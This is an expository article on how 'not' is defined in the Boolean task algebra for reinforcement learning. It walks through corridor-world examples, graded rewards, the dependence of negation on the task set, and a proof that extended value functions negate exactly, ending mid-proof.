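# Negation in the Boolean task algebra for reinforcement learning: how "not" is defined, when it is exact, and what breaks it

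## Goal-reaching tasks and the difficulty of saying "not"

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The Boolean task algebra lets such an agent combine tasks it has already learned using "and", "or" and "not". For example, an agent that has learned to collect blue objects and, separately, to collect squares can then collect squares that are not blue. Researchers call this solution zero-shot because it comes from values the agent already has, with no further training. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) introduced the algebra in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* and proved that the combined behaviour is optimal for a restricted family of tasks.

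The algebra is attractive because it saves training. Reinforcement learning in complex environments generally takes millions of samples, and a single environment can have many tasks. If there are *n* places where the agent can finish, and a task is a list of the places that count as success, there are 2ⁿ tasks. Earlier work had forerunners of "and" and "or", but none of "not", which is awkward to define because a reward is a number, and a number such as 2 has no obvious opposite.

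### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement-learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, dynamics and rewards. A state describes the agent's situation, such as its square on a grid, and an action is something the agent can do there. The dynamics determine which state comes next, and the reward is a number the agent receives for each action. Dynamics are deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. They are stochastic, or random, if the action leads to one of several next states with certain probabilities, as on a slippery floor. In the Boolean task algebra, all tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics, and differ only in their rewards.

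A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects while it follows the policy, and the value of a state is the expected return from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\,\big]$$

Here $s_0$ is the agent's starting state, the policy π picks each action, and 𝔼 is the average over whatever is random.

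The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the policy π afterwards. The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, assumes the best possible policy from then on. When the dynamics are deterministic and *s′* is the state that follows, the optimal Q-values obey Bellman's equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

An agent with a correct table of $Q^*$ does not need to plan, because it can simply take the action with the highest entry in each state. Q-learning, the algorithm that Nangue Tasse and colleagues adapt, fills in the table from experience by moving each entry towards the right-hand side of the equation. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network replaces it.

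### Tasks that end

The algebra deals with tasks that end when the agent reaches a terminal state. It does not use discounting, which keeps the return finite in problems that run forever by multiplying each later reward by a further power of a discount factor below one. The terminal states shared by all the tasks form the goal set, *G*. In each task, some of these goals are desirable and the others are not. The reward for a move before the end (the step reward) is the same in every task, and only the reward for ending at a goal (the terminal reward) varies.

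Such problems are a form of the shortest-path problem. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, analyze them in terms of costs, where a reward of −0.1 is a cost of 0.1. They call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability one from every starting state, and improper otherwise. Their main theorem requires that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one starting state. With deterministic dynamics, this means that a path leads from every state to the destination and that every cycle avoiding the destination has a positive total cost. Under these conditions (and a technical one, which holds whenever there are finitely many actions), Bellman's equation has exactly one solution, repeated updates converge to it from any initial guess, and some proper policy is optimal.

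Nangue Tasse and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for rewards, that the value of a policy that never terminates is unbounded below. A step reward of zero would not satisfy this. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that their results no longer hold for stopping problems in which the agent incurs no cost until it stops, because a policy that never stops then has zero cost.

### A world with three goals

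In one example, three corridors lead from the start state to goals A, B and C, which are 2, 5 and 9 moves away respectively. The agent can turn round in a corridor, and the dynamics are deterministic. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching a desired goal gives 2, and reaching an undesired goal gives −0.1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used the same rewards for moves and desired goals in their first experiments, in the Four Rooms grid world.

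The agent has learned the task "reach A", in which A gives a reward of 2 and the other goals give −0.1. If it walks straight to A, its return is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. For the task "not A", B and C should give a reward of 2, and A should give −0.1.

| Goal | Moves from start | Return in "reach A" | Return in "not A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| B | 5 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| C | 9 | −1.0 | 1.1 |

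The best behaviour for "not A" is therefore to walk to B, for a return of 1.5. The difficulty is finding a rule that derives this behaviour from what the agent learned about "reach A" and that works for every task, and two obvious rules fail.

### Flipping the sign of every reward

One possible definition of "not A" swaps good and bad by multiplying every reward in the task of reaching A by −1. Reaching A then gives a reward of −2, which looks right, and reaching B or C gives 0.1. But each move, which used to give −0.1, now also gives 0.1.

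The agent could walk to B for a return of 0.6 or to C for a return of 1.0. It could also step in and out of a corridor repeatedly, collecting 0.2 each time. After ten moves, its return equals that of going to C, and the eleventh move takes it higher. The return can grow without limit, so an agent that maximizes it never reaches a goal.

In the terms of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, the step out and back is a loop, and the flip changes its cost from 0.2 to −0.2, so their loop condition fails. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) covers problems where loops may have zero or negative cost but the optimal cost stays finite. Even then, an improper policy may be optimal, the optimal cost may not satisfy Bellman's equation, and the standard algorithms may not converge to the optimal cost. The flipped version of "reach A" is worse still, because its optimal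 cost is not finite.

A discount factor makes the sum finite, but the agent still wanders instead of going to a goal. With a factor of 0.9, wandering forever is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1.0, while walking to C is worth about 0.65.

In the discounted version, the agent also cannot get the values for the negated task by putting a minus sign in front of its learned values. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) studied how optimal Q-values change when a task's rewards are transformed, in a discounted setting that allows random dynamics and arbitrary rewards. For the sign flip, they obtain only a lower bound. The optimal Q-value of the flipped task is at least −Q, where Q is the optimal Q-value of the original. This is because the best policy in the original task becomes the worst when the signs are reversed,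 and its return is then −Q. The bound can be far below the true optimum. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, "reach A" has a value of 1.43 at the start, so the lower bound for the flipped task is −1.43, while the true optimum is 1.0.

The difficulty comes from the step reward, which does not specify which goals are desirable. A workable "not" must leave the step reward unchanged and change only the rewards for reaching goals. The algebra's rule does this by reflecting a task's rewards between those of a best-case and a worst-case task.

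### Negating an ordinary value function

Suppose then that "not A" has the sensible rewards, with 2 for reaching B or C and still −0.1 for each move. We might still try to derive its Q-values from those of "reach A", for instance by preferring the action with the lowest Q-value in "reach A". The optimal Q-values at the start state show how well this works.

| First move | Q* in "reach A" | Negated | Q* in "not A" |
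|---|---|---|---|
| towards A | 1.8 | −1.8 | 1.3 |
| towards B | 1.6 | −1.6 | 1.5 |
| towards C | 1.6 | −1.6 | 1.3 |

The entries for B and C in the first column are equal because an optimal agent that has taken one step towards either turns back and goes to A, making four moves in all. Neither entry depends on how far away B and C are, or on whether those corridors contain goals at all. In "not A" the two moves have different values because a step towards B starts the best route (1.5), while a step towards C is a detour on the way to B (1.3).

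No rule that computes the new Q-value from the stored one alone can work, whether it flips the sign or does something more complicated. Such a rule would have to turn 1.6 into 1.5 for one move and into 1.3 for the other.

An agent that acts on the negated values anyway must break a tie at the start between the corridors to B and C. It then walks away from A to the end of the corridor it chose. If there were a fourth corridor that ended in a blank wall, the first step into it would also have a Q-value of 1.6. An agent that chose this corridor would walk to the wall and push against it forever, because turning back would bring it nearer to A. The negated values encode "get as far from A as possible" rather than "reach some goal other than A".

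Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the general problem with "and". They consider two tasks that each have several desired goals and share one of them. An ordinary value function stores only the value of the best attainable goal, which is the nearest one when all desired goals give the same reward and all moves carry the same penalty. In states where the shared goal is not the best for either task, the agent has no information about it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, give the same reason for not using ordinary values. The 2020 solution was to have the agent learn a separate value for each goal it might intend to reach.

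### Composition before 2020

Work leading up to the algebra combined tasks with "or" and with an approximate "and". Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, considered control problems that share their dynamics and running costs and differ only in their final costs. For a special class of these problems, including noisy ones, replacing the optimal cost *v* with exp(−*v*) makes Bellman's equation linear, so weighted sums of old solutions solve new problems exactly. The combined final cost is low wherever one of the originals is low, which makes it a soft "or". In a simulated arm with two targets, the combined controller settles on one of them during the movement. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argued that "and" is more useful for robots, as in moving to a target and avoiding an obstacle. They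 used entropy-regularised learning, which also rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. They averaged the Q-functions of the separate tasks and proved a bound on the loss that grows with the disagreement between the two policies. Their robot stacked Lego bricks while avoiding a tower of them. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, showed that such averages are too optimistic where the policies disagree, because averaging treats both returns as achievable at once. They added a learned correction that in principle recovers the optimal policy for any weighted average of two reward functions. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, proved that the maximum of the ordinary Q-functions is exactly optimal for "or" when the dynamics are deterministic and the tasks differ only in their terminal rewards. *Composing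 Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents the result at greater length.

Ordinary values are enough for "or" because the agent needs only the better of the two tasks' best outcomes. They are not enough for "and", and averaging the rewards is a doubtful substitute even when the agent solves the averaged task perfectly. Suppose the desired goals are A and C in one task and B and C in another, so that their conjunction is "reach C". In the averaged task, C gives a reward of 2, but A and B still give 0.95 each. If C is 9 moves away, the agent goes there, for a return of 1.1 against 0.75 at A. If C is 13 moves away, its return drops to 0.7 and the agent goes to A, which is a desired goal in only one of the two tasks. Nangue Tasse describes a similar failure in a video game in a blog post about the algebra. An agent using the averaged values for "collect blue objects" and "collect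 squares" was supposed to collect the blue square. Unless the square was already close by, the agent got stuck, for example halfway between a beige square and a blue circle.

None of these methods had a "not", and "or" and "and" cannot replace it. Applied to "reach A" alone, they only produce "reach A" again. Nangue Tasse and colleagues calculate that *K* learned tasks yield 2ᴷ − 1 tasks with "or" alone, and up to 2 to the power 2ᴷ with all three operations. For two learned tasks, that is 3 tasks compared with up to 16.

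## Defining "not" between a best-case and a worst-case task

The Boolean task algebra defines the negation of a task relative to a set of tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume (Assumption 1) that the tasks in this set share the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics, and that their rewards differ only at the goals in *G*.

The dynamics determine when the agent's run ends, so tasks with the same dynamics have the same terminal states. The step reward may depend on the state and the action, but it must do so in the same way in every task. Crossing mud can carry a larger penalty than crossing a road, for instance, if each penalty is the same across tasks. A list of terminal rewards is therefore enough to identify a task. In the world with three corridors, "reach A" is the list (2, −0.1, −0.1), the rewards for A, B and C in order.

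### The bounding tasks and the three rules

The universal task gives, for each action in each state, the highest reward that any task in the set gives there. The empty task gives the lowest:

$$r_{\text{univ}}(s,a) = \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} r_M(s,a) \qquad r_{\text{empty}}(s,a) = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} r_M(s,a)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the task set and $r_M$ is the reward function of task *M*. The maximum may come from a different task at each goal. If "reach A", "reach B" and "reach C" each give a reward of 2 only at the goal they name, the universal task gives 2 at all three. The definition also requires the set to contain both bounding tasks.

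The rules for "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "and" (∧) then act on rewards:

$$r_{\neg M}(s,a) = r_{\text{univ}}(s,a) + r_{\text{empty}}(s,a) - r_M(s,a)$$

For two tasks *M* and *N*, "or" takes the larger reward and "and" takes the smaller, for each action in each state:

$$r_{M \vee N} = \max\{r_M, r_N\} \qquad r_{M \wedge N} = \min\{r_M, r_N\}$$

The rule for "not" reflects each reward between the two bounds, so a reward some distance above the lower bound becomes one the same distance below the upper bound. For a move before the end, all tasks give the same reward $r_{s,a}$, so both bounds equal it and the rule returns $r_{s,a} + r_{s,a} - r_{s,a} = r_{s,a}$. At a goal where the bounds are a high value $r_U$ and a low value $r_\varnothing$, the rule swaps the two values, since $r_U + r_\varnothing - r_U = r_\varnothing$ and $r_U + r_\varnothing - r_\varnothing = r_U$.

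| Task | Each move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | −0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Reach A" | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Not A" | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |

The last row has the rewards that "not A" should have. Flipping the sign of every reward is the same formula with the two bounds adding up to zero everywhere, including on moves, so it turned the penalty for moving into a reward.

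### Tasks with two terminal rewards form a Boolean algebra

A Boolean algebra is a set with operations "not", "or" and "and" that obey the usual laws of propositional logic. To obtain one, Nangue Tasse and colleagues add Assumption 2, that every terminal reward in every task is either $r_U$ or $r_\varnothing$. Their Theorem 1 states that such tasks form a Boolean algebra, with the universal task as its top element, 1, and the empty task as its bottom element, 0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use seven axioms, which rest on different properties of the rewards:

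| Axiom | Statement | What makes it hold for tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | a ∧ a = a ∨ a = a | Minimum and maximum |
| Commutativity | a ∧ b = b ∧ a; a ∨ b = b ∨ a | Minimum and maximum |
| Associativity | a ∧ (b ∧ c) = (a ∧ b) ∧ c; likewise for ∨ | Minimum and maximum |
| Absorption | a ∧ (a ∨ b) = a ∨ (a ∧ b) = a | Minimum and maximum |
| Distributivity | a ∧ (b ∨ c) = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c); likewise with ∧ and ∨ exchanged | Minimum and maximum |
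| Identity | 0 ∧ a = 0; 0 ∨ a = a; 1 ∧ a = a; 1 ∨ a = 1 | The bounding tasks |
| Complements | a ∧ ¬a = 0; a ∨ ¬a = 1 | Two-valued terminal rewards |

The first five laws hold for the minimum and maximum of any real numbers, so they hold for the rewards in each state. The identity laws follow because no task gives a higher reward than the universal task or a lower one than the empty task. For example, the minimum of $r_{\text{univ}}$ and $r_M$ is always $r_M$. The 2020 proof uses two-valued rewards at this step too, though this is unnecessary. The master's thesis *A Task Algebra For Agents In Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, 2020) derives the identity laws from the bounds alone.

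Only the complement laws involve "not". To prove that "*M* and not *M*" is the empty task, take a goal and consider the two rewards that *M* can give there:

$$\min\{r_M,\; r_U + r_\varnothing - r_M\} = \begin{cases} \min\{r_U,\, r_\varnothing\} = r_\varnothing & \text{if } r_M = r_U \\ \min\{r_\varnothing,\, r_U\} = r_\varnothing & \text{if } r_M = r_\varnothing \end{cases}$$

The reward at every goal is therefore $r_\varnothing$. Each move still gives the step reward, which is the same in both tasks. These are the rewards of the empty task. Taking the maximum instead of the minimum gives $r_U$ in both cases, so "*M* or not *M*" is the universal task.

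The theorem also requires the task set to contain the result of every operation. A set with only "reach A" and the two bounding tasks satisfies both assumptions but lacks "not reach A", the task with rewards of 2 at B and C and −0.1 at A. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof avoid this problem by defining the task set as all the tasks that can be formed with two terminal reward values. They match each task with its set of desired goals and prove that this correspondence preserves the operations, so "not" becomes the complement of a set, "or" the union and "and" the intersection. The master's thesis has the same result in a slightly more general form, where the reward at a goal may also depend on the agent's action there.

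In the Four Rooms grid world, which has one goal at the centre of each room, Nangue Tasse and colleagues train an agent on two tasks: "top", where the desired goals are in the two upper rooms, and "left", where they are in the two rooms on the left. The top-left room is "top and left", but the other three rooms require "not". The top-right room is "top and not left", the bottom-left room is "left and not top", and the bottom-right room is "not top and not left". Every task is a set of rooms, so the agent can express 15 of the 16 possible tasks using these four expressions, alone or joined with "or". The remaining task, which has no desired goals, is any task combined with its negation by "and", such as "top and not top".

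### What survives when rewards are graded

A designer may want to say that one goal is excellent and another merely acceptable. With two-valued rewards this is impossible, but the reflection rule itself works for any reward between the bounds. Write σ for the sum of the universal and empty rewards at a goal, which is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 in the corridor world. Negating twice gives σ − (σ − *r*) = *r*, so double negation still returns the original task. De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (*M*₁ or *M*₂)" into "not *M*₁ and not *M*₂" and vice versa, also survive. Subtracting two rewards from σ reverses their order, so the larger one becomes the smaller:

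$$\sigma - \max\{r_1,\, r_2\} = \min\{\sigma - r_1,\; \sigma - r_2\}$$

The complement laws fail. Halfway between 2 and −0.1 lies 0.95, and 1.9 − 0.95 = 0.95, so a goal that pays 0.95 pays the same in the negated task. Suppose a task *M* gives 2 at B, 0.95 at C and −0.1 at A:

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | −0.1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| not *M* | 2 | −0.1 | 0.95 |
| *M* and not *M* | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.95 |
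| *M* or not *M* | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |

The contradictory instruction "*M* and not *M*" should be the empty task, in which the agent does best by stopping at A, the nearest goal, for a return of −0.3. Instead the agent prefers C and walks nine moves to reach it, for a return of 0.05.

The size of the failure depends on how far the reward *r* is from the midpoint *m* = σ/2. At each goal, the reward for "*M* and not *M*" is *m* − |*r* − *m*|. This equals the lower bound only when *r* is one of the bounds, and exceeds it by the most, 1.05 in this example, when *r* is at the midpoint. A terminal reward slightly below 2 therefore breaks the law only slightly.

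Changing the definition of "not" cannot make graded rewards satisfy the complement laws as long as "and" is the minimum and "or" is the maximum. Suppose some other rule gives a negated goal the reward *x* when the original reward is *r*. The complement laws require the smaller of *r* and *x* to be the lower bound and the larger to be the upper bound, so *r* must itself be one of the bounds.

The same compromise appears in fuzzy logic, where a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, and which Nangue Tasse gives as an example of a De Morgan algebra. We can convert a terminal reward to a degree of truth by taking its distance from the lower bound as a fraction of the distance between the two bounds. Reflection then takes a degree *t* to 1 − *t*. A reward of 0.95 is halfway between the bounds, so it and its negation both have degree 0.5.

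### Lattices, De Morgan algebras and graded goals

The master's thesis arranges these results into three structures, each adding a condition on the rewards. It first orders the tasks, placing one below another if no action in any state has a higher reward in the first task than in the second. The "or" of two tasks is the lowest task above both, and their "and" is the highest task below both. A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair of elements has such a least upper bound and greatest lower bound.

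| Structure | Condition on the rewards | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Task lattice | None beyond Assumption 1 | "Or" and "and" |
| De Morgan task algebra | Upper and lower bounds | Also "not", with double negation and De Morgan's laws |
| Boolean task algebra | Only two terminal values | Also the complement laws |

"Not" reflects a task between the best-case and worst-case tasks, so it requires both to exist. If terminal rewards can be arbitrarily high, there is no best-case, or universal, task, and "not" is undefined even though "or" and "and" still work.

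In a thesis, Nangue Tasse shows how graded rewards change what "not" means in a grid where the agent can stop at any position. In the graded version of the task "left", the terminal reward rises as the agent stops closer to the left wall. Its negation gives the highest reward at the right wall, so "not left" means "go right". If the left wall gives a high reward and every other position gives the same low reward, "not left" means "stop anywhere except the left wall". Nangue Tasse also considers the contradiction "left and not left, and down and not down". With graded rewards, it sends the agent to the centre of the grid, but with two-valued rewards, no position is desirable.

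The two readings of "not" are useful for different instructions. A person who tells a robot not to go left may want it to go the other way, or may only want to rule out one place. The choice of rewards determines which meaning applies. Under the graded version, contradictory instructions can produce sensible-looking behaviour, so a mistake in an instruction may go unnoticed.

Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024), repeats the comparison with a robot arm that packs 10 red and 10 blue objects into a bin. A state is the number of objects of each colour in the bin, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 states, and a "done" action ends the task. The terminal rewards range from 0 to 1 depending on how close the bin's contents are to the desired ones. Moves give no reward, but a discount factor of 0.95 favours finishing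 sooner.

The negation of "pack all the red objects" is "unpack all the red objects". Suppose, for illustration, that the graded reward is *k*/10 when the bin holds *k* red objects. The negation's reward is then 1 − *k*/10, which is highest when the bin holds no red objects. The reward for "pack all red and not pack all red" is the smaller of the two, which peaks at *k* = 5. The thesis reports corresponding behaviour for the two colours together, with the arm packing exactly half of the red and half of the blue objects. If the task instead gives a reward of 1 when all ten red objects are in the bin and 0 otherwise, its negation gives 1 in every other state. The arm can then finish the negated task at once unless all the red objects are already in the bin.

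The doctoral thesis also loosens Assumption 1. It allows the three operations to be defined on rewards in stochastic environments and for tasks whose step rewards differ. The Boolean laws hold as long as each reward equals one of the two bounds for its transition (a state, an action and the next state), and these bounds can vary between transitions. For example, a set of tasks in which the reward is 5 or −0.1 for A, and 2 or −0.1 for B and C, still forms a Boolean algebra if it contains all the combinations.

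*Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) treats logical composition as a set of operations on a lattice of tasks. In their slides, the researchers say they want agents that people can instruct, for instance in ordinary language, and that can solve tasks "beyond Boolean rewards". They argue in the abstract that logic gives people an understandable way to specify tasks. Their poster adds that specifying rewards is hard and that combining them arbitrarily may not produce the desired tasks.

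The definition of "not" on rewards covers more tasks than those in which an agent can negate its learned values exactly. The poster by Nangue Tasse and colleagues still lists deterministic dynamics, shared termination and shared step rewards among its assumptions for exact negation of learned values. It does not list two-valued terminal rewards, and the 2020 paper had already noted that zero-shot negation does not need them.

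### The same task can have different negations

Because the bounds come from the task set, adding a task can change the negation of another task that has not itself changed. The following example is a direct application of the definition and does not come from the literature. Start with all the two-valued tasks in the corridor world, and add one that pays 5 at A and −0.1 at B and C. The universal task now pays 5 at A and still pays 2 at B and C. "Reach A" still pays 2 at A, but its negation changes:

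| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal task | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty task | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Reach A" | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Not A" | 5 − 0.1 − 2 = 2.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Return in "not A" from the start | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

An agent that follows "not A" now walks straight to A, the opposite of what the words suggest. The arithmetic is consistent, because the reward of 2 at A is now slightly below the midpoint of 2.45, so its reflection is slightly above it. The new reward at A does not have to be as high as 5. From the start state, anything above 3.8 makes A the best goal in "not A".

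The reversal of preferences fails because the bounds add up to 4.9 at A but to 1.9 at B. For two goals *g* and *h*, the reflection rule gives

$$r_{\neg M}(g) - r_{\neg M}(h) = [\sigma(g) - \sigma(h)] - [r_M(g) - r_M(h)]$$

If σ is the same at both goals, negation reverses the sign of the difference between their rewards. Otherwise, the goal with the larger σ also gets a bonus. Here A's bonus is 3.0, which is more than the 2.1 by which A's reward exceeded B's in "reach A", so A still has the higher reward after negation.

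*World Value Functions* (2022) avoids this problem by defining a maximum task that gives the highest reward, R_MAX, at every goal and a minimum task that gives the lowest, R_MIN, at every goal. With R_MAX = 5 and R_MIN = −0.1, "not A" gives a reward of 2.9 at A and 5 at B and C. The returns from the start are 2.7 for A, 4.5 for B and 4.1 for C, so the agent goes to B. The negation still depends on the bounds, but it always reverses the task's ranking of goals by reward.

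Even with two-valued rewards, negation depends on the task set. Suppose the set contains only the empty task, "reach A", "reach B" and "reach A or B", so that the reward at C is −0.1 in all of them. These four tasks form a Boolean algebra whose universal task has a reward of 2 at A and B but −0.1 at C. "Not A" is then "reach B". If the set contains all eight two-valued tasks, "not A" is again "reach B or C". Negation therefore takes the complement within the set of goals that are desirable in the universal task.

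With enough freedom in choosing the bounds, any task can be the negation of any other that shares its step rewards. Take two tasks *M* and *N*, and use "*M* or *N*" as the upper bound and "*M* and *N*" as the lower. The larger and the smaller of two numbers add up to the same total as the numbers themselves, so at each goal

$$\max\{r_M, r_N\} + \min\{r_M, r_N\} - r_M = r_N$$

and "not *M*" is exactly *N*.

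Nangue Tasse gives an example from the packing domain, where the task "pack or unpack all the red objects" rewards a bin with either all of them or none. Its negation is to have exactly half of the red objects in the bin under one pair of bounds, and to pack or unpack all the blue objects under another. Negations can also change unintentionally when an agent keeps receiving new tasks, because any task that raises the highest reward at a goal also raises the reward there for the negations of all earlier tasks.

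## The proof that learned values can be negated exactly

The reflection rule gives the rewards of a negated task, but the agent still needs to know how to act. The algebra is meant to make this possible without training on the new rewards from scratch. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the agent can apply the same rule to values it has already learned. The result is exact if the agent has stored a separate value for each goal it might intend to reach.

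### One value for each intended goal

An extended value function has three inputs: a state *s*, an intended goal *g* and an action *a*. It is built on an extended reward function, which is the task's own reward function with one change:

$$\bar r(s,g,a) = \begin{cases} \bar r_{\text{MIN}} & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal other than } g \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives the usual rewards for moving and for ending at the intended goal. If it ends at any other goal, it receives a large negative reward, the wrong-goal penalty $\bar r_{\text{MIN}}$. In the task "reach A", an agent that intends to reach B and ends there receives −0.1, because B is an undesired goal. If it intends to reach B but ends at A, it receives the penalty, even though the task rewards A.

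For each intended goal, the optimal extended Q-values obey their own Bellman equation. In a non-terminal state *s*, if action *a* leads to *s′*,

$$\bar Q^*(s,g,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} \bar Q^*(s',g,a')$$

The part of the function that belongs to one intended goal is called a slice. Each slice is an ordinary value function for a version of the task in which the agent has to end at that goal. At the start of the corridor world, the slices for "reach A" are as follows:

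| First move | Intending A | Intending B | Intending C |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards A | 1.8 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| towards B | 1.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| towards C | 1.6 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

The first column is the ordinary Q-function of "reach A", in which the moves towards B and C have the same value. The other two columns show which corridor leads to B and which to C, and that C is farther away.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues compare the extended value function with one Leslie Kaelbling proposed in 1993, which measures the distance from each state to each goal. The extended value function also includes what each goal is worth in the current task. Later work calls it a world value function. In *World Value Functions*, the agent builds its own goal set from the states where its runs have ended.

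### How large the penalty must be

The penalty has to be large enough that an agent intending to reach a distant goal never prefers to stop at a nearer one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues require

$$\bar r_{\text{MIN}} \le \min\{\, r_{\text{MIN}},\; (r_{\text{MIN}} - r_{\text{MAX}})\,D \,\}$$

Here all rewards in all tasks lie between $r_{\text{MIN}}$ and $r_{\text{MAX}}$, and *D* is the diameter of the environment. The diameter is the largest number of steps that a shortest route between two states can take. Since the agent cannot leave a terminal state, this maximum must include only pairs of states that a route connects.

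In the corridor world, the longest such route starts one square short of B and goes back through the start state to C, which takes 4 + 9 = 13 moves. The rewards lie between −0.1 and 2, so the penalty must be at most (−0.1 − 2) × 13 = −27.3. This bound is conservative, since any penalty below −1.3 would work in these corridors. An agent in a real environment may not know the diameter, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest using the lowest finite number the computer's data type can represent.

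The algebra therefore needs bounded rewards for a second reason, besides ensuring that the universal and empty tasks exist. Without bounds, whatever penalty the designer chose, some task could give a reward at C so low that an agent intending to reach C would do better to stop at A and take the penalty.

### Learning all the slices from the same experience

The agent learns these values with a modified form of Q-learning. It begins with an empty list of goals and moves at random until a run ends, then adds the run's final state to the list. From then on, it usually takes the action with the highest value for any goal on the list. With a small probability it takes a random action instead, which lets it find new goals.

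After every action, the agent updates its entry for each goal *g* on the list, whichever goal it was heading for:

$$\bar Q(s,g,a) \leftarrow \bar Q(s,g,a) + \alpha\,\big[\text{target} - \bar Q(s,g,a)\big]$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards its target. The target depends on where the action led:

| Outcome of the action | Target |
|---|---|
| A non-terminal state *s′* | the reward plus the highest entry for *g* in *s′* |
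| The goal *g* | the reward |
| A different goal | the wrong-goal penalty |

A single run can train every slice because the consequences of an action do not depend on which goal the agent was pursuing. Suppose the agent is training on "reach A", has A, B and C on its list of goals, and ends at B. Its entry for B moves towards a low reward, because B is undesired, while its entries for A and C move towards the penalty. The environment only has to supply the usual rewards and signal that the run has ended. The agent does need a larger table, with one copy of the ordinary Q-table for each goal.

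The pseudocode in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' supplementary material contains an error. In the case of a different goal, it adds a fraction of the penalty without first subtracting the current entry from it, so the entry would fall by the same amount at every visit and never settle. The version in *World Value Functions* includes the subtraction, and it also has the agent pick a goal at the start of each run and head for it.

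### The best route to a goal is the same in every task

The proof starts with Lemma 2, which concerns an agent with a fixed intended goal *g*. If a policy is optimal for reaching *g* in one task, it is optimal for reaching *g* in every task, at least until the agent arrives.

The lemma is easiest to prove when every move has a negative reward and $r_{\text{MAX}}$ is at least zero, as in the corridor world. (If all rewards are negative, zero can serve as the upper bound.) Suppose the agent can reach *g*. The shortest route brings at most *D* rewards, each no lower than $r_{\text{MIN}}$, so it has a return of at least $D\,r_{\text{MIN}}$. If the agent ends at a different goal, it collects some negative rewards on the way and then the penalty, so its return is below

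$$\bar r_{\text{MIN}} \;\le\; D\,(r_{\text{MIN}} - r_{\text{MAX}}) \;\le\; D\,r_{\text{MIN}}$$

Going to *g* is therefore always better. (Strictly, a route of *D* moves brings *D* + 1 rewards, because the terminal reward comes on top, so *D* + 1 is the safer number to use in the formula. In the corridor world this makes no difference. The worst return for reaching an intended goal is −1.4, and ending at a wrong one gives −27.4 at best.)

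The published proof works by contradiction. If stopping at the wrong goal were optimal, the rewards on the way there would have to add up to at least $D\,r_{\text{MAX}}$, the total from receiving the highest possible reward at every step of the longest route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues rule out a total that high.

Once the agent is certain to end at *g*, the terminal reward doesn't affect its choice of route, because that reward is the same for every route. The best route is the one with the highest total of step rewards, which are the same in all tasks. Changing the task from "reach A" to "not A" changes the reward at B, but the best route to B is still straight down the same corridor.

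The agent may also be unable to reach *g* from some states. It then has to end at another goal, where it receives the same penalty in every task. All the rewards in this part of the slice are identical across tasks, so the values are too.

### Reflecting the values

It follows that each extended Q-value is the sum of two parts, only one of which depends on the task. This is Corollary 1. For a goal that the agent can reach,

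$$\bar Q^*_M(s,g,a) = G^*_{s:g,a} + r_M(g)$$

The first term, $G^*_{s:g,a}$, is the sum of the step rewards when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the best route to *g*. This sum is negative. The second term is the terminal reward for *g* in task *M*. If the agent cannot reach *g*, the second term is the wrong-goal penalty.

Theorem 3 applies this to negation. The negated task has a terminal reward of $r_{\text{univ}}(g) + r_{\text{empty}}(g) - r_M(g)$ at *g*, and its route cost is the same as in every other task. Writing *G* for the route cost,

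$$\begin{aligned} \bar Q^*_{\neg M} &= G + r_{\text{univ}}(g) + r_{\text{empty}}(g) - r_M(g) \\ &= \big[G + r_{\text{univ}}(g)\big] + \big[G + r_{\text{empty}}(g)\big] - \big[G + r_M(g)\big] \\ &= \bar Q^*_{\text{univ}} + \bar Q^*_{\text{empty}} - \bar Q^*_M \end{aligned}$$

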